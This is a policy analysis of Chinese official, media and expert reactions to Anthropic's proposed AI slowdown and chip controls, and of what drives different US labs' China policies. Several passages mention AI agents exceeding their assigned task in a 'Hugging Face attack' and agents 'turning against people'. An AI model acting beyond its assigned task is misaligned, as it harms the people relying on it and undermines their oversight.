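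His answer the next day makes that unlikely. When Bloomberg asked him to elaborate, Guo said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against losing control of it, Guancha reported. He pointed to version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese authorities had released the day before with an updated classification of risks. He also said that a few countries or companies could not produce an effective solution alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel.

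Within three days of the essay, the Chinese government had publicly agreed with Amodei that people might lose control of AI, but disagreed about who should write the rules. Guo didn't say whether China would slow down. Bloomberg had also asked how China judged the risk of AI-made biological weapons, and Guo offered only a general promise to prevent misuse. Amodei thinks a treaty on these weapons is the one the two countries could probably sign.

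China's security officials fear both AI and America's use of it. On September 13, a senior official published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, according to Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). ABC News reported that the head of the Ministry of State Security had called for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks in a recent article, probably the same essay.

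In its best-known statement, issued on September 9, the commerce ministry accused the United States of pursuing technological hegemony in AI. It was responding to the American agencies' advisory on distillation. Stan reported that the ministry had called Amodei's proposal further proof of that pursuit, but Amodei published his essay three days after the statement. Global Times later quoted the statement in an article about the essay, which may explain the confusion.

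According to Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), however, the commerce ministry accused Washington of tying the interests of individual companies and investors to national security. It also complained that some American AI companies abused their market position by writing broad regional restrictions into their user agreements. It called these restrictions "overlord clauses", a common Chinese term for unfair conditions that a stronger party imposes, and suspected that Washington was using the distillation charges to justify them.

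The ministry named no company, but the description fits both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic presents its ban on Chinese-owned customers as a security measure, while the ministry treats such bans as mistreatment of customers by a dominant supplier. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies, and in the same statement offered "constructive and professional" discussion through the official dialogue.

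### State media and the experts they quote

Global Times, a nationalist tabloid in the Communist Party's main newspaper group, attacked the essay within a day. Beijing Daily reposted its commentary, *瞄准中国AI！美国"科技右翼"端出冷战剧本* (2026), whose title roughly means "Targeting China's AI! America's 'tech right' brings out a Cold War script". According to the commentary, Amodei wanted to cut off China's supplies first, widen the gap, and only then negotiate a conditional joint slowdown.

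That is a fair summary of the order of his argument, though he didn't insist on a strict sequence. "Tech right" is a strange label for him. Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February, after the company refused to drop its limits on military use.

The commentary also concedes that rapid progress in AI has brought real safety risks, including a crisis of control, and that every country shares them. This leads to its best argument, that China supplies so much of the world's AI, much of it open, that a slowdown without China would achieve little. It adds that splitting the industry in two would raise the danger of losing control, because each side would learn less from the other's mistakes (higher "trial-and-error costs", in its words). Amodei agrees that global pacing needs China, but not that China should therefore get the chips.

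The next day Global Times published a longer report in English, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Its reporters counted 12 mentions of China in the essay and interviewed three experts.

Xiang Ligang, a veteran commentator on telecoms and technology policy, accused Amodei of contradicting himself. Xiang said that Amodei admits pacing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation, yet wants restrictions on chips, computing power and models, and openly hopes to widen the American lead. Xiang called this "inappropriate", "groundless" and "hostile".

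Xiang has found a real difficulty, although the two demands don't strictly contradict each other, since rivals often negotiate while trying to weaken each other. Amodei wrote that his measures would slow China enough to widen the lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", which he considers the most important years for AI's effect on world politics. Beijing would have to restrain its labs in the same years that Washington was also holding them back. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute in the United States, raised Beijing's likely question with the Associated Press: if China can't have frontier compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

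Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, directs research on embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) at an institute in Shenzhen. He said talk of danger could raise a company's value. If a technology will decide national security and even the future of civilisation, he argued, its maker becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary company. Governments give it more attention, newcomers find it harder to enter the market, and investors value it more highly. Chinese companies presumably have the same incentive, since they can also gain from convincing officials that their work matters to the nation. Liu limited his claim to the short term and said people should take the long-term risks seriously.

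Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, said Amodei's remarks reflected several considerations, including commercial ones. Chinese open models were challenging Anthropic's closed ones on cost, performance and popularity with developers worldwide, she said, so Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models and technology to protect his advantage. Her account was more careful than the headline above it, which described his remarks as driven by commercial interests.

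Global Times also quoted the BBC, The Atlantic and an American investor, Chamath Palihapitiya, all on the suspicion that Anthropic wanted to control the technology. Chinese criticism of Anthropic borrows heavily from American criticism, so when Global Times agrees with a Silicon Valley investor about Amodei's motives, it may be repeating the investor's view rather than reaching the same view independently.

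Guancha, a nationalist news site, mocked American technology leaders for fearing both that AI would run out of control and that China would catch up. It then repeated Western warnings that AI might already be getting out of control and that Washington should face the danger instead of talking about competition. Guancha took the danger seriously but treated it as a problem of the American industry.

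Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times with a very large following, went further in *胡锡进：美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了* (Hu, 2026). He accepted that AI agents were showing signs of turning against people, but denied that Amodei had suddenly discovered a sense of responsibility. He compared American AI to an oversized brain with a feeble body. In his account, it has too little electricity, manufacturing and practical work, so it sits at home, gets bored and makes trouble. He said Chinese AI was growing a body along with its brain because it already had work in banks, factories, power grids and hospitals.

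This lets Hu believe in the danger without asking anything of Chinese labs, but it doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents had a task and went beyond it. Chinese labs train similar models with similar methods, and a large power grid doesn't make an agent stay within its instructions. A badly behaved agent that runs a factory can also do more damage than an idle one.

### The Fudan analysis

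The most thorough Chinese study of Anthropic's motives came three months before the essay. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) was written by five authors at Fudan University's centre for global AI governance in Shanghai. It responds to *When AI Builds Itself*, a June 4 report in which Anthropic's in-house institute warned that AI might be designing and training its own successors within two years. Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares three days before that report.

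The five researchers argue that Anthropic had long been preparing its safety narrative, starting with its military work. The company introduced Claude models built for national security customers in June 2025 and won a defence contract the next month. It refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and repeated these "red lines" so often that they became part of its brand. When the Defense Department asked it to remove them in early 2026, Anthropic refused and later sued over the government's response, which gave the red lines far more publicity.

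Anthropic also published regular reports on criminals and hackers who misused Claude. In April 2026 it went further and withheld a model, Mythos Preview, because of such threats, saying it had found thousands of serious software flaws. It gave access to about 40 organisations, then to about 150. In the Fudan account, Anthropic's message in each report was that the danger was close and the company could reduce it. The institute, which Anthropic set up in March under its co-founder Jack Clark, turned that message into policy proposals. Clark estimated a chance of about 60% that AI would improve itself recursively by the end of 2028.

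Parts of this are hard to explain as marketing. The researchers themselves note that Anthropic expected the dispute with the Defense Department to cost it billions of dollars in revenue. They also call the June report a "pause initiative", but the request in the passage they quote is only for the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" development.

The researchers make a stronger argument when they ask whom Anthropic's safety rules protect. The ban on mass surveillance covers Americans, and neither red line restricts foreign intelligence work. The researchers cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency, where they helped it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. Amodei would answer that democracies need such capabilities. But protections for Americans give a Chinese official no obvious reason to feel safer,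 and a promise to slow down means less to China if the company making it is helping an agency whose targets include China.

The researchers also doubt that any pause could work. Labs can train models secretly in private data centres, thousands of companies and universities would fall outside an agreement, and AI might advance several generations during negotiations. They add that no major country wants to restrict itself. Anthropic had already said that checking compliance would be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, so the two sides agree that verification would be difficult. The researchers hardly discuss how Chinese labs would respond to a verified offer, though they note that a pause would need both countries.

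All 24 of the study's references are in English, and many of the critics of Anthropic it cites are American, including David Sacks, Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and Altman, who called the company's approach "fear-based marketing". The Chinese scholars carefully arranged Western reporting, but their study contains little independent evidence about Anthropic.

### Chinese writers who accept part of the case

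Jinduan (锦缎), an independent business publication, took the safety argument more seriously than any of the state outlets did. The title of its 2026 piece *阿莫迪的响指* ("Amodei's finger snap") refers to Thanos, the film villain who wipes out half of all life by snapping his fingers. The writer suggests that when the leaders of a race all ask for a speed limit, either there is a cliff ahead or they want to keep their lead for good, and that the "cruellest guess is that both are right."

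The article finds Amodei's evidence from recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack sound. The writer thinks alignment research takes time that money can't buy, which is a good reason to slow down rather than just spend more on safety. The writer also credits Amodei for admitting to similar incidents at Anthropic, and calls the embedded evaluators a real commitment because they could publish their main findings without Anthropic's editorial approval.

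Then the article turns to the timing. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached about $65 billion by the end of July, but monthly growth had dropped to about 8%. Investors hoped for $100 to $120 billion by the end of the year. At 8% a month for five months, revenue would reach

65 × 1.08⁵ ≈ 95.5 billion dollars,

just short of the target. A company about to sell shares can't easily discuss its finances in public, the writer argues, but its chief executive can publish an essay about humanity, and investors may then see slower growth as prudence. The calculation shows that the essay was convenient for Anthropic. It doesn't show that revenue was the reason for it, and the writer doesn't think it was the only one. Treating Amodei as a pure schemer or a pure idealist, the article says, assumes that a person can have only one hand.

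Jinduan agrees with Xiang that the essay joins two policies, the speed limit and the containment of China, and calls them two sides of the same menu. The writer adds that the American companies can set a pace for one another but not for open models, and that Chinese open models were already taking away the American companies' power to set prices. Amodei has the same worry from the American companies' side.

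Some Chinese scientists recognized the danger of AI improving itself before Amodei made it the reason for a slowdown. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua and other Chinese researchers joined Western scientists such as Yoshua Bengio in a statement of red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This red line resembles the international speed limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei discussed in his September 2026 essay, but the scientists didn't tie it to either country's lead in AI.

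Concordia AI works in the same way. In July 2025 it and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks. The framework has red lines that developers should never cross and lower "yellow lines" that give early warning, much like the thresholds in the American labs' safety policies. Concordia's staff were discussing a coordinated slowdown with American companies in October 2026, while state media were still treating the idea as a trick. Concordia's business is to explain each side to the other, so it has good reasons not to attack Anthropic in public, and its silence on the chip policy shouldn't count as approval.

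Wang Yiwei, a professor of international relations at Renmin University, accused Washington of being a thief crying "stop thief". But he also told the news site Huanqiu that although China was right to choose open models, it should face their safety risks and control them through rules and cooperation (*美前国防官员撰文炒作"中国AI威胁"*, 2026). Hassabis had warned about the same risks a few weeks earlier.

Chinese executives have accepted a different part of the American account, the part about chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at 20% or less. He explained that American labs could devote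 huge amounts of compute to research, while serving customers used up most of what Alibaba had. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, warned at the same event that the gap might be widening.

Liang and Lin confirm Anthropic's premise that the controls hurt, but they don't endorse its conclusion that Washington should tighten them, and Liang's remark was a complaint. Executives may also exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weaker model and support their requests for import permits. Hu Xijin wrote in July that the chip blockade couldn't stop China's rise in AI, but commentators have their own reasons to say so, and Liang and Lin are much better sources on what limits a Chinese lab.

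### Engineers, the ban and "adversarial nation"

Yao Shunyu is the best-known engineer to have left an American lab partly over its position on China. He trained as a physicist at Tsinghua and Stanford, joined Anthropic on October 1, 2024, and worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on the reinforcement learning behind Claude 4. He left in September 2025, the month Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, and moved to Google DeepMind. (The Yao Shunyu who worked on agents at OpenAI and then returned to China is someone else. Their names differ by one Chinese character and sound the same.)

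In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, published on his own website, Yao (2025) wrote that about 40% of his reason was "I strongly disagree with the anti-china statements Anthropic has made". He singled out a recent public announcement that had called China an "adversarial nation", though he believed most people at Anthropic would disagree with such statements. He wrote that the other 60% was more complicated and involved internal information he couldn't share.

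The percentages come from Yao alone, and the larger one could cover anything from research priorities to pay. In the same post, he recommended Anthropic as one of the best places for physicists to start in AI. Chinese retellings tend to leave out some of this. PEdaily's *投资人开始堵姚顺宇* (2026), an article from a Chinese venture capital news service (投资界), keeps both percentages but describes the 40% as a "fundamental disagreement over values", without mentioning China. The summary that the site Huxiu put above the article gives values as the main reason Yao left, although he gave them the smaller percentage.

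This engineer objected to the way Anthropic spoke about China, but he was still willing to work for an American lab. He went straight to Google DeepMind, whose chatbot is also unavailable in mainland China. Google DeepMind has said far less about China than Anthropic has, and that seems to have mattered to him.

The phrase also became harsher in translation. Hu Xijin, in *美国的科学叛徒们惊叫"狼来了"* (2026), translated it as 敌对国家, which is closer to "enemy state", whereas an "adversary" in American policy writing can be any serious rival. Hu cited the phrase and the ban on Chinese-owned customers as evidence that Anthropic was waging a cold war against Chinese companies, and called this a great step backwards for scientific ethics.

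Yao's case also matters to Anthropic's wider strategy, which relies partly on competition for recruits to spread its practices. He is one of the few people who might consider working for either Anthropic or a Chinese lab. PEdaily reports that China's big technology companies all want to hire him, and cites a 2025 count in which 57% of top AI researchers had earned their first degree at a Chinese university. If Anthropic's language drives such people away, the company loses one of its few ways to influence Chinese labs.

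Yao told an interviewer in 2026 that he probably wouldn't stay at Google long, and Chinese investors were hoping he would found a company. He had recently told a Chinese event by video that the hard part of recursive self-improvement was checking that an improvement was real and would last. Investors in China have already put large sums into start-ups working on recursive self-improvement. Any international limit on the speed of AI development would have to cover these start-ups as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

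Other engineers' reactions to the September 2025 ban are much harder to find. The clearest response came from Zhipu, which within days offered to help Claude's users in China switch to its own models, as it had done when OpenAI cut off Chinese developers the year before. That offer was marketing and doesn't show what Zhipu's engineers thought. The offer and one resignation are too little evidence to establish how Chinese engineers in general saw the ban.

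Anger rose again in July 2026, when Chinese media reported that Anthropic had hidden code aimed at Chinese users in its programming tool, Claude Code. *Claude Code藏木马事件之后，中美在AI领域竞争已经进入了更残酷的新阶段* (2026), a furious post by the independent blog Xinghai Qingbaoju (星海情报局), said the blogger had never seen such a shameless company, one that waved the flag of safety while putting Trojans on Chinese people's computers. A Trojan is malicious software disguised as a useful program; Hu used the milder term "surveillance code". Anthropic bars users in China, so the code may have been meant to catch people who got round the ban. That wouldn't excuse hiding it, and programmers who had relied on Claude Code probably took it more personally than anything in Amodei's essays.

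### Whether they tell the companies apart

Anthropic gets the most attention by far. In August a state news portal, China.com.cn, ran a commentary whose headline warned against "individual American companies" disturbing global AI cooperation for private gain. Anthropic was the only company in the commentary's keywords. But the articles that discuss OpenAI are almost as critical of it.

Hu Xijin's July column called both companies' leaders traitors to science. He wrote that Altman had used a "coup" to turn a public-interest laboratory into a machine for making money. Global Times' *成了"中国水军"？这些美国人气笑了* (2026) accused OpenAI of smearing China with a report on China-linked social media accounts, and said the company had betrayed its original promise of openness. Its reporters had a point about the evidence, because OpenAI acknowledged that most of the accounts' posts had attracted very little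 attention.

| Writer or outlet | Anthropic | OpenAI | Musk or xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology Daily, state newspaper, July | Bars Chinese users; helps the NSA with cyberattacks | Bars Chinese users; limits its new model to approved partners | US forces used Grok in lethal operations |
| Hu Xijin, commentator, July and September | Led the distillation "slander"; called China hostile | Betrayed its public mission | Right to warn about America's electricity shortage |
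| Fudan researchers, June | Uses safety to build its brand before a share sale | Cited as a critic of Anthropic | Mentioned as a signer of the 2023 pause letter |
| Jinduan, independent, September | Sincere, with very good timing | Backs a slowdown partly because of its huge compute bills | Joined a tacit truce among rivals |

The first row comes from Science and Technology Daily's *谁才是全球AI领域的"超级反派"？* ("Who Is the Real 'Super Villain' of Global AI?", 2026), in which the columnist Hu Dingkun responds to an American congressman who had cast China as the villain. Hu contrasts American companies that shut out Chinese users with Chinese models that anyone may use, and mentions approvingly that Microsoft and Airbnb were exploring Chinese models. He then calls for the two countries to work together on AI's safety risks.

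Chinese media seem to judge Western AI companies more by what they do for Chinese technology than by what they say about safety. In June, People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) linked OpenAI's Greg Brockman, as a large donor, to a political network spreading fear of China. Two months later, Huanqiu presented him as one of the "more rational" American voices because he had called Moonshot's Kimi K3 a pretty good model. The same passage quoted Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wanted to sell chips to China and praised Chinese open models. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, bars Chinese-owned customers and published the most detailed accusations of distillation, so it would probably get bad press in China even if Amodei had never written about slowing down.

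Google DeepMind hardly appears in this argument. Guancha listed Hassabis among those who agreed with Amodei but said nothing more about him. Hassabis has proposed a US-led standards body, which Beijing might well dislike, but he hasn't combined the proposal with demands about chips. Chinese commentators have said too little about him or Mistral to know whether their silence reflects goodwill or lack of interest.

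Chinese reaction to OpenAI's standards plan is even harder to find. The company published the plan on September 21, after most of the Chinese comment on Amodei had appeared, and no detailed response from a Chinese ministry or well-known scholar has become prominent. The news portal Phoenix summarised Altman's speech to the Security Council two days later, so Chinese readers could learn what he was proposing.

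Guo's answer of September 15 is the best indication of the official view. He said that a few countries or companies couldn't solve the problem alone and that the UN should lead, whereas OpenAI wanted the United States to lead and named ten other countries, but not China. Huanqiu reported that on July 16, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Chinese officials could accept much of what OpenAI wants to standardise, such as human oversight and the classification of incidents, since Guo also asked for better measures against loss of control. They would be more likely to object to Washington's leadership and the Commerce Department's role.

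## Why the companies' positions differ

Many of Anthropic's Chinese and American critics think its China policy is about money. The companies' positions may also differ because of what their leaders believe about authoritarian governments, what they need from Washington, or what their staff will accept. None of these explanations fits all seven companies. Business interests fit Microsoft best, while the explanation based on leaders' beliefs fits Anthropic best. Relations with Washington explain much of how the companies talk about China, and there is little evidence that staff have shaped their positions.

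### Earnings from China

If money decided the matter, companies that earn a lot from China would avoid offending Beijing, and companies that only compete with Chinese firms would want restrictions. The amounts at stake vary widely:

| Company | Money from China | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Several hundred million dollars", given up | 7–11% of 2025 revenue, if this means $300–500 million |
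| Microsoft | About $3 billion (fiscal 2023) | About 1.5% |
| Meta | About $18 billion (2024) | About 11% |
| Tesla, Musk's car company | $21 billion (2025) | 22% |

Amodei gave Anthropic's figure in February 2026, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, without explaining how he reached it or what period it covered. The percentage is based on 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion, which Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). Microsoft's share comes from Brad Smith, who gave it to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023.

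China blocks Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so Meta's revenue from China comes from Chinese companies that advertise to people elsewhere. Fortune (2025), citing a Reuters investigation, reported that about $3 billion of the $18 billion Meta received from these advertisers came from ads for scams, illegal gambling and other banned products. Meta's revenue breakdown for 2025, reproduced by edgar.tools (2026), lists $53.8 billion for the Asia-Pacific region and has no separate line for China.

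Musk has the most to lose in China. Besides Tesla's sales there, its Shanghai factory built about half of the cars the company delivered worldwide in 2024. He has never campaigned for chip controls, which fits the commercial explanation. But between 2023 and 2025, he went from promising that Beijing would join an international framework to describing Chinese companies as xAI's toughest rivals. Tesla's dependence on China can't explain that change because it stayed steady, with China providing 22% of revenue in 2023, 21% in 2024 and 22% in 2025, according to the annual report figures in edgar.tools' *Segment Reporting and Information about Geographic Areas*. xAI's growth into a serious competitor might explain it. Musk also has large interests in the US, since SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, relies heavily on US government contracts.

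Meta's near-silence on chip controls also fits, but Zuckerberg called for a lasting American advantage in AI in the same year Meta earned the $18 billion. He may have judged that Beijing wouldn't punish him by cutting Chinese exporters off from their foreign customers.

Microsoft earns too little in China for those sales to explain much about its position, and its business elsewhere is a better guide. Smith wanted looser chip limits for friendly countries, where Microsoft builds data centres, and the GAIN AI Act would give American buyers priority. Both would help a large cloud company. Business interests don't explain why Mustafa Suleyman, who also works at Microsoft, talks about China so differently from Smith. Suleyman held similar views when he ran Inflection, so he probably brought them with him. A company's sales in China are therefore weak grounds for calling its support for cooperation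 insincere.

### Could Anthropic's sacrifice pay for itself?

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that the company's ban on Chinese-owned customers put national security "ahead of our near-term profit interest" (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). That wording leaves open the possibility that Anthropic could profit from the ban in the longer term. When Anthropic announced the ban, one reason it gave was that Chinese-owned firms could use Claude to "compete globally" with American and allied technology companies. Chhabra likewise argued that American AI shouldn't help Chinese platforms win market share abroad. Without the ban, Anthropic would be one of the companies facing that competition.

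*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. A loss of $300–500 million is roughly 0.4% to 0.7% of that, but the lost customers might have grown. Huxiu reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, meaning that existing customers spent roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. If the barred companies had done the same, the loss would be $2.7–4.5 billion, or 4% to 7% of revenue. The ban would then pay for itself only if weaker Chinese competition raised Anthropic's other revenue by at least that much.

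About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, which exposes it to falling prices (Kedrosky 2026, *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*). If cheap open-weight models forced Anthropic to cut those prices by 10% and usage didn't rise, its total revenue would fall by about 8%. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou 2026), Anthropic told investors that distillation could let competitors launch products at lower cost.

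Anthropic also buys compute, with commitments that Huxiu puts at more than $530 billion over eight to ten years. Chips that Nvidia can't sell to China are available to American buyers, which could lower the price, and a 1% saving on those commitments would be over $5 billion. The link between Nvidia's chip supply and Anthropic's costs is loose, because about $225 billion of the spending will go to Google and Amazon, which design their own AI chips.

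The critics are right that Anthropic's policy could be good business, but it is harder to show that Anthropic adopted it for that reason. Amodei was arguing for chip controls in October 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese competition an obvious threat to American labs. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and two weeks later Chhabra asked senators to stop Nvidia from selling H200 chips to China. A company thinking mainly of money could have lobbied for the controls and still served its Chinese-owned customers abroad, since no law required it to drop them.

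Chhabra asked Congress and the administration to consider restricting access to frontier models across the whole industry. Anthropic's rivals would then have lost sales to Chinese companies too. Someone who believed in Anthropic's ban would also want this, because a Chinese company that can't buy Claude can try OpenAI's models instead.

OpenAI is the best evidence against a purely commercial explanation of Anthropic's position. It competes with the same cheap Chinese models, has never officially sold its services in China and also needs vast numbers of chips. Yet Altman said in 2025 that he doubted chip controls worked, and in 2026 OpenAI proposed safety rules that included no chip restrictions. If business interests decided the companies' positions, two firms in such similar circumstances should want similar things from Washington. Anthropic's interests probably make its policy easier to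 maintain, but they don't explain why it went so much further than OpenAI.

### Beliefs about authoritarian governments

Someone who sincerely holds a belief should express it consistently to different audiences and apply it to governments other than China's, including the American one. Amodei has been fairly consistent across audiences, making much the same argument about autocracies in essays for general readers and in a dispute with the US military.

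Amodei's dispute with the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) is evidence that he doesn't invoke democracy only to hurt Chinese rivals. He opened his February 2026 statement by affirming the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat "our autocratic adversaries". He then refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, which he considered incompatible with democratic values. If he cared about those values only as an argument against Chinese rivals, he had no reason to apply them to a valuable customer. His other refusal, over fully autonomous weapons, is weaker evidence because he mostly objected that the technology wasn't reliable enough yet, and he thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence.

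Amodei's record on other autocracies is mixed. In July 2025, Wired published a message in which he told staff that Anthropic would seek money from Gulf states. He admitted that this could enrich dictators, but said it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from it. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined an Anthropic investment round that September, the same month the company barred Chinese-owned customers. Amodei distinguished taking a government's money from giving it control of powerful AI, and Qatar isn't close to building a frontier model. His concern seems to be autocracies that could become AI powers, which makes China a special case.

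His beliefs matter more because shareholders can't easily overrule him. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must weigh its public purpose against investors' financial interests. A trust will elect most of the board, and the seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. This control doesn't guarantee that the company will accept losses. Mowshowitz thought that in the prospectus Anthropic had played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

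Belief explains less of OpenAI's position. In March 2025, it asked the White House to promote "democratic AI" around the world. Two months later, it announced a huge data centre in Abu Dhabi, whose government is not democratic. OpenAI could reply that it would rather have the Emirates use American technology than Chinese, but that is an argument about American influence rather than democracy.

### Relations with Washington

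Companies that need chips, permits and contracts have good reasons to ask an administration for what it already wants. Microsoft's reaction to the AI Diffusion Rule fits this. When the Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025, Microsoft president Brad Smith said he was confident that the company could comply fully. About six weeks later, with Trump in office, he urged the new government to loosen it. Smith may have disliked the rule all along and seen a better chance to change it, but even then, the timing of his request depended on the change of government.

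OpenAI's position changed more. Altman asked Congress in May 2023 to create an agency that would license powerful models. By March 2025, under an administration hostile to regulation, OpenAI wanted safety testing to be voluntary and presented most of its other requests as ways to beat China. The political climate is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's position in September 2026, when it supported mandatory rules while Trump was publicly opposing guardrails.

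Anthropic has kept asking for tighter chip controls under both Biden and Trump. In April 2025 it supported keeping the Diffusion Rule and strengthening parts of it, and the next month the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council, testified that December that the Biden administration had not been "decisive or rapid enough" in protecting the American lead.

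Chhabra adapted his language to the Trump administration. He credited the first Trump administration with starting the controls on chipmaking equipment, praised the second for withholding Nvidia's Blackwell chips from China, and promised recommendations to extend "American dominance". But he also asked the administration to refuse exports of H200-class chips, and warned that relaxing the controls could be as big a mistake as letting China into the World Trade Organization. Six days later, Trump announced he would allow H200 sales. Anthropic kept opposing them, so its loyalty to Washington doesn't explain its position on chips.

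Anthropic's toughness on China may still have been partly meant to earn goodwill. Amodei cited the lost Chinese revenue as proof of patriotism near the start of his February statement, when the Defense Department was threatening to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The department confirmed the label anyway on March 4, as Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), although he said it affected only customers' use of Claude directly in the department's contracts.

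In June the government restricted Anthropic's two newest models as well. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst quoted in Fortune (2026), thought such interventions could drive foreign customers to suppliers in their own countries. He said China has some such suppliers, while Europe has no real equivalent.

Anthropic later warned investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It could have avoided much of this risk by dropping its objections to H200 sales and its call for binding rules, which suggests that pleasing the White House was not its main aim.

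### Staff

Every leading American lab depends on researchers from China. Seven of the first 11 recruits Zuckerberg announced for Meta's superintelligence lab in mid-2025 had degrees from Chinese universities. If staff shaped companies' positions, the need to keep such researchers would presumably discourage hostile language at every lab, so it can't easily explain why Anthropic speaks more harshly than Google DeepMind.

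Yao Shunyu's departure from Anthropic is the only well-documented resignation over the company's statements on China. Others may have left quietly or never applied. Anthropic seems to have had no general difficulty keeping staff. The venture firm SignalFire estimated in May 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. Amodei was already a prominent supporter of chip controls by then, but the estimate predates the ownership ban and doesn't separate out Chinese researchers.

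Two months after Yao published his reasons, Chhabra told the senators that the contest was "between systems of government, not peoples" and that Anthropic's concern wasn't with Chinese people. He may have been answering complaints from colleagues or repeating a distinction that American officials often make, but the policy didn't soften either way.

The clearest example of staff changing a company's conduct in China is older, and the staff involved pushed in the opposite direction. In 2018, about 1,400 Google employees signed a letter protesting Dragonfly, a censored search engine the company was developing for China. Google abandoned the project, though Vice President Mike Pence had also demanded that it do so. In 2026, AI workers again organised in large numbers, this time over how fast AI was advancing. Amodei moved towards their view on pace but kept his position on chips.

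A company's policy can also depend on whom it hires to write it. Chhabra came from the White House and argues much as an American security official would. Anthropic has since announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar will be its first chief global affairs officer. He previously led the Carnegie Endowment, which hosted the Singapore dialogue between Anthropic's staff and Chinese experts, so he may be more interested in diplomacy.

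Foreign employees may have more to fear from the US government than from Anthropic's language. Anthropic warned investors that its policy advocacy could lead to visa measures against its staff, and that immigration limits could make technical hiring harder, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026). The article did not report any such visa measures so far.

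## Does a large lead make safety cooperation more likely?

Anthropic's China policy assumes that the United States will get more safety, and more cooperation from Beijing, if it is far ahead. OpenAI has used a weaker version of the idea, treating the American lead as influence for founding a global body. The full argument has four premises:

1. Developers in a close race put less effort into safety.
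2. A lead gives the developers in front time to slow down.
3. A lead gives their government bargaining power over its rival.
4. Export controls produce the lead.

The worry about close races is the oldest part of the argument. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how one company could gain speed by spending less on safety, leading rivals that expect to fall behind to cut their own safety spending. The link to export controls is newer. Hawks, as Rhodium Group summarizes them, reason that if AI that builds better AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept those limits only if China slows down too, so export controls should be as strict as possible.

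Some of the premises could be true and others false. Controls might slow China, for instance, and also make it less willing to talk.

### How long a lead lasts

The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose the best Chinese lab, working at its normal speed, would need *L* months to reach the level the best American lab has today. The American lab slows to a fraction *f* of normal speed, and the Chinese lab works at a fraction *g*. After *t* months the lead is *L* + *ft* − *gt*, so it runs out when

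*t* = *L*/(*g* − *f*).

If an American lab with a six-month lead slows to half speed (*f* = 0.5) while a Chinese lab works at full speed (*g* = 1), the lead lasts 12 months. The American lab makes six months' worth of progress in that time, so it gains six months for safety work. If export controls cut the Chinese lab's speed to 0.75, the lead lasts 24 months and the American lab gains 12 months, the minimum Amodei hoped for in September.

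Distillation changes the result. Suppose half of the Chinese lab's normal progress comes from its own research and half from copying new American models, so that *g* = 0.5 + 0.5*f*. When the American lab slows down, the Chinese lab slows down too. At *f* = 0.5, *g* is 0.75 and the lead lasts 24 months without any controls. A lab that only copied would have *g* = *f* and never catch up.

This is awkward for Anthropic, because the more Chinese progress depends on distillation, the less American labs risk by slowing down. If the leading lab paused, a lab that relies on distillation could still close part of the gap, since it wouldn't yet have learned everything it could from the models already on sale. But it would struggle to overtake the leader that way. Blocking distillation would lower *g* further at first. If the Chinese lab then built up its own research, its rate of progress would no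 longer depend on what the American lab did.

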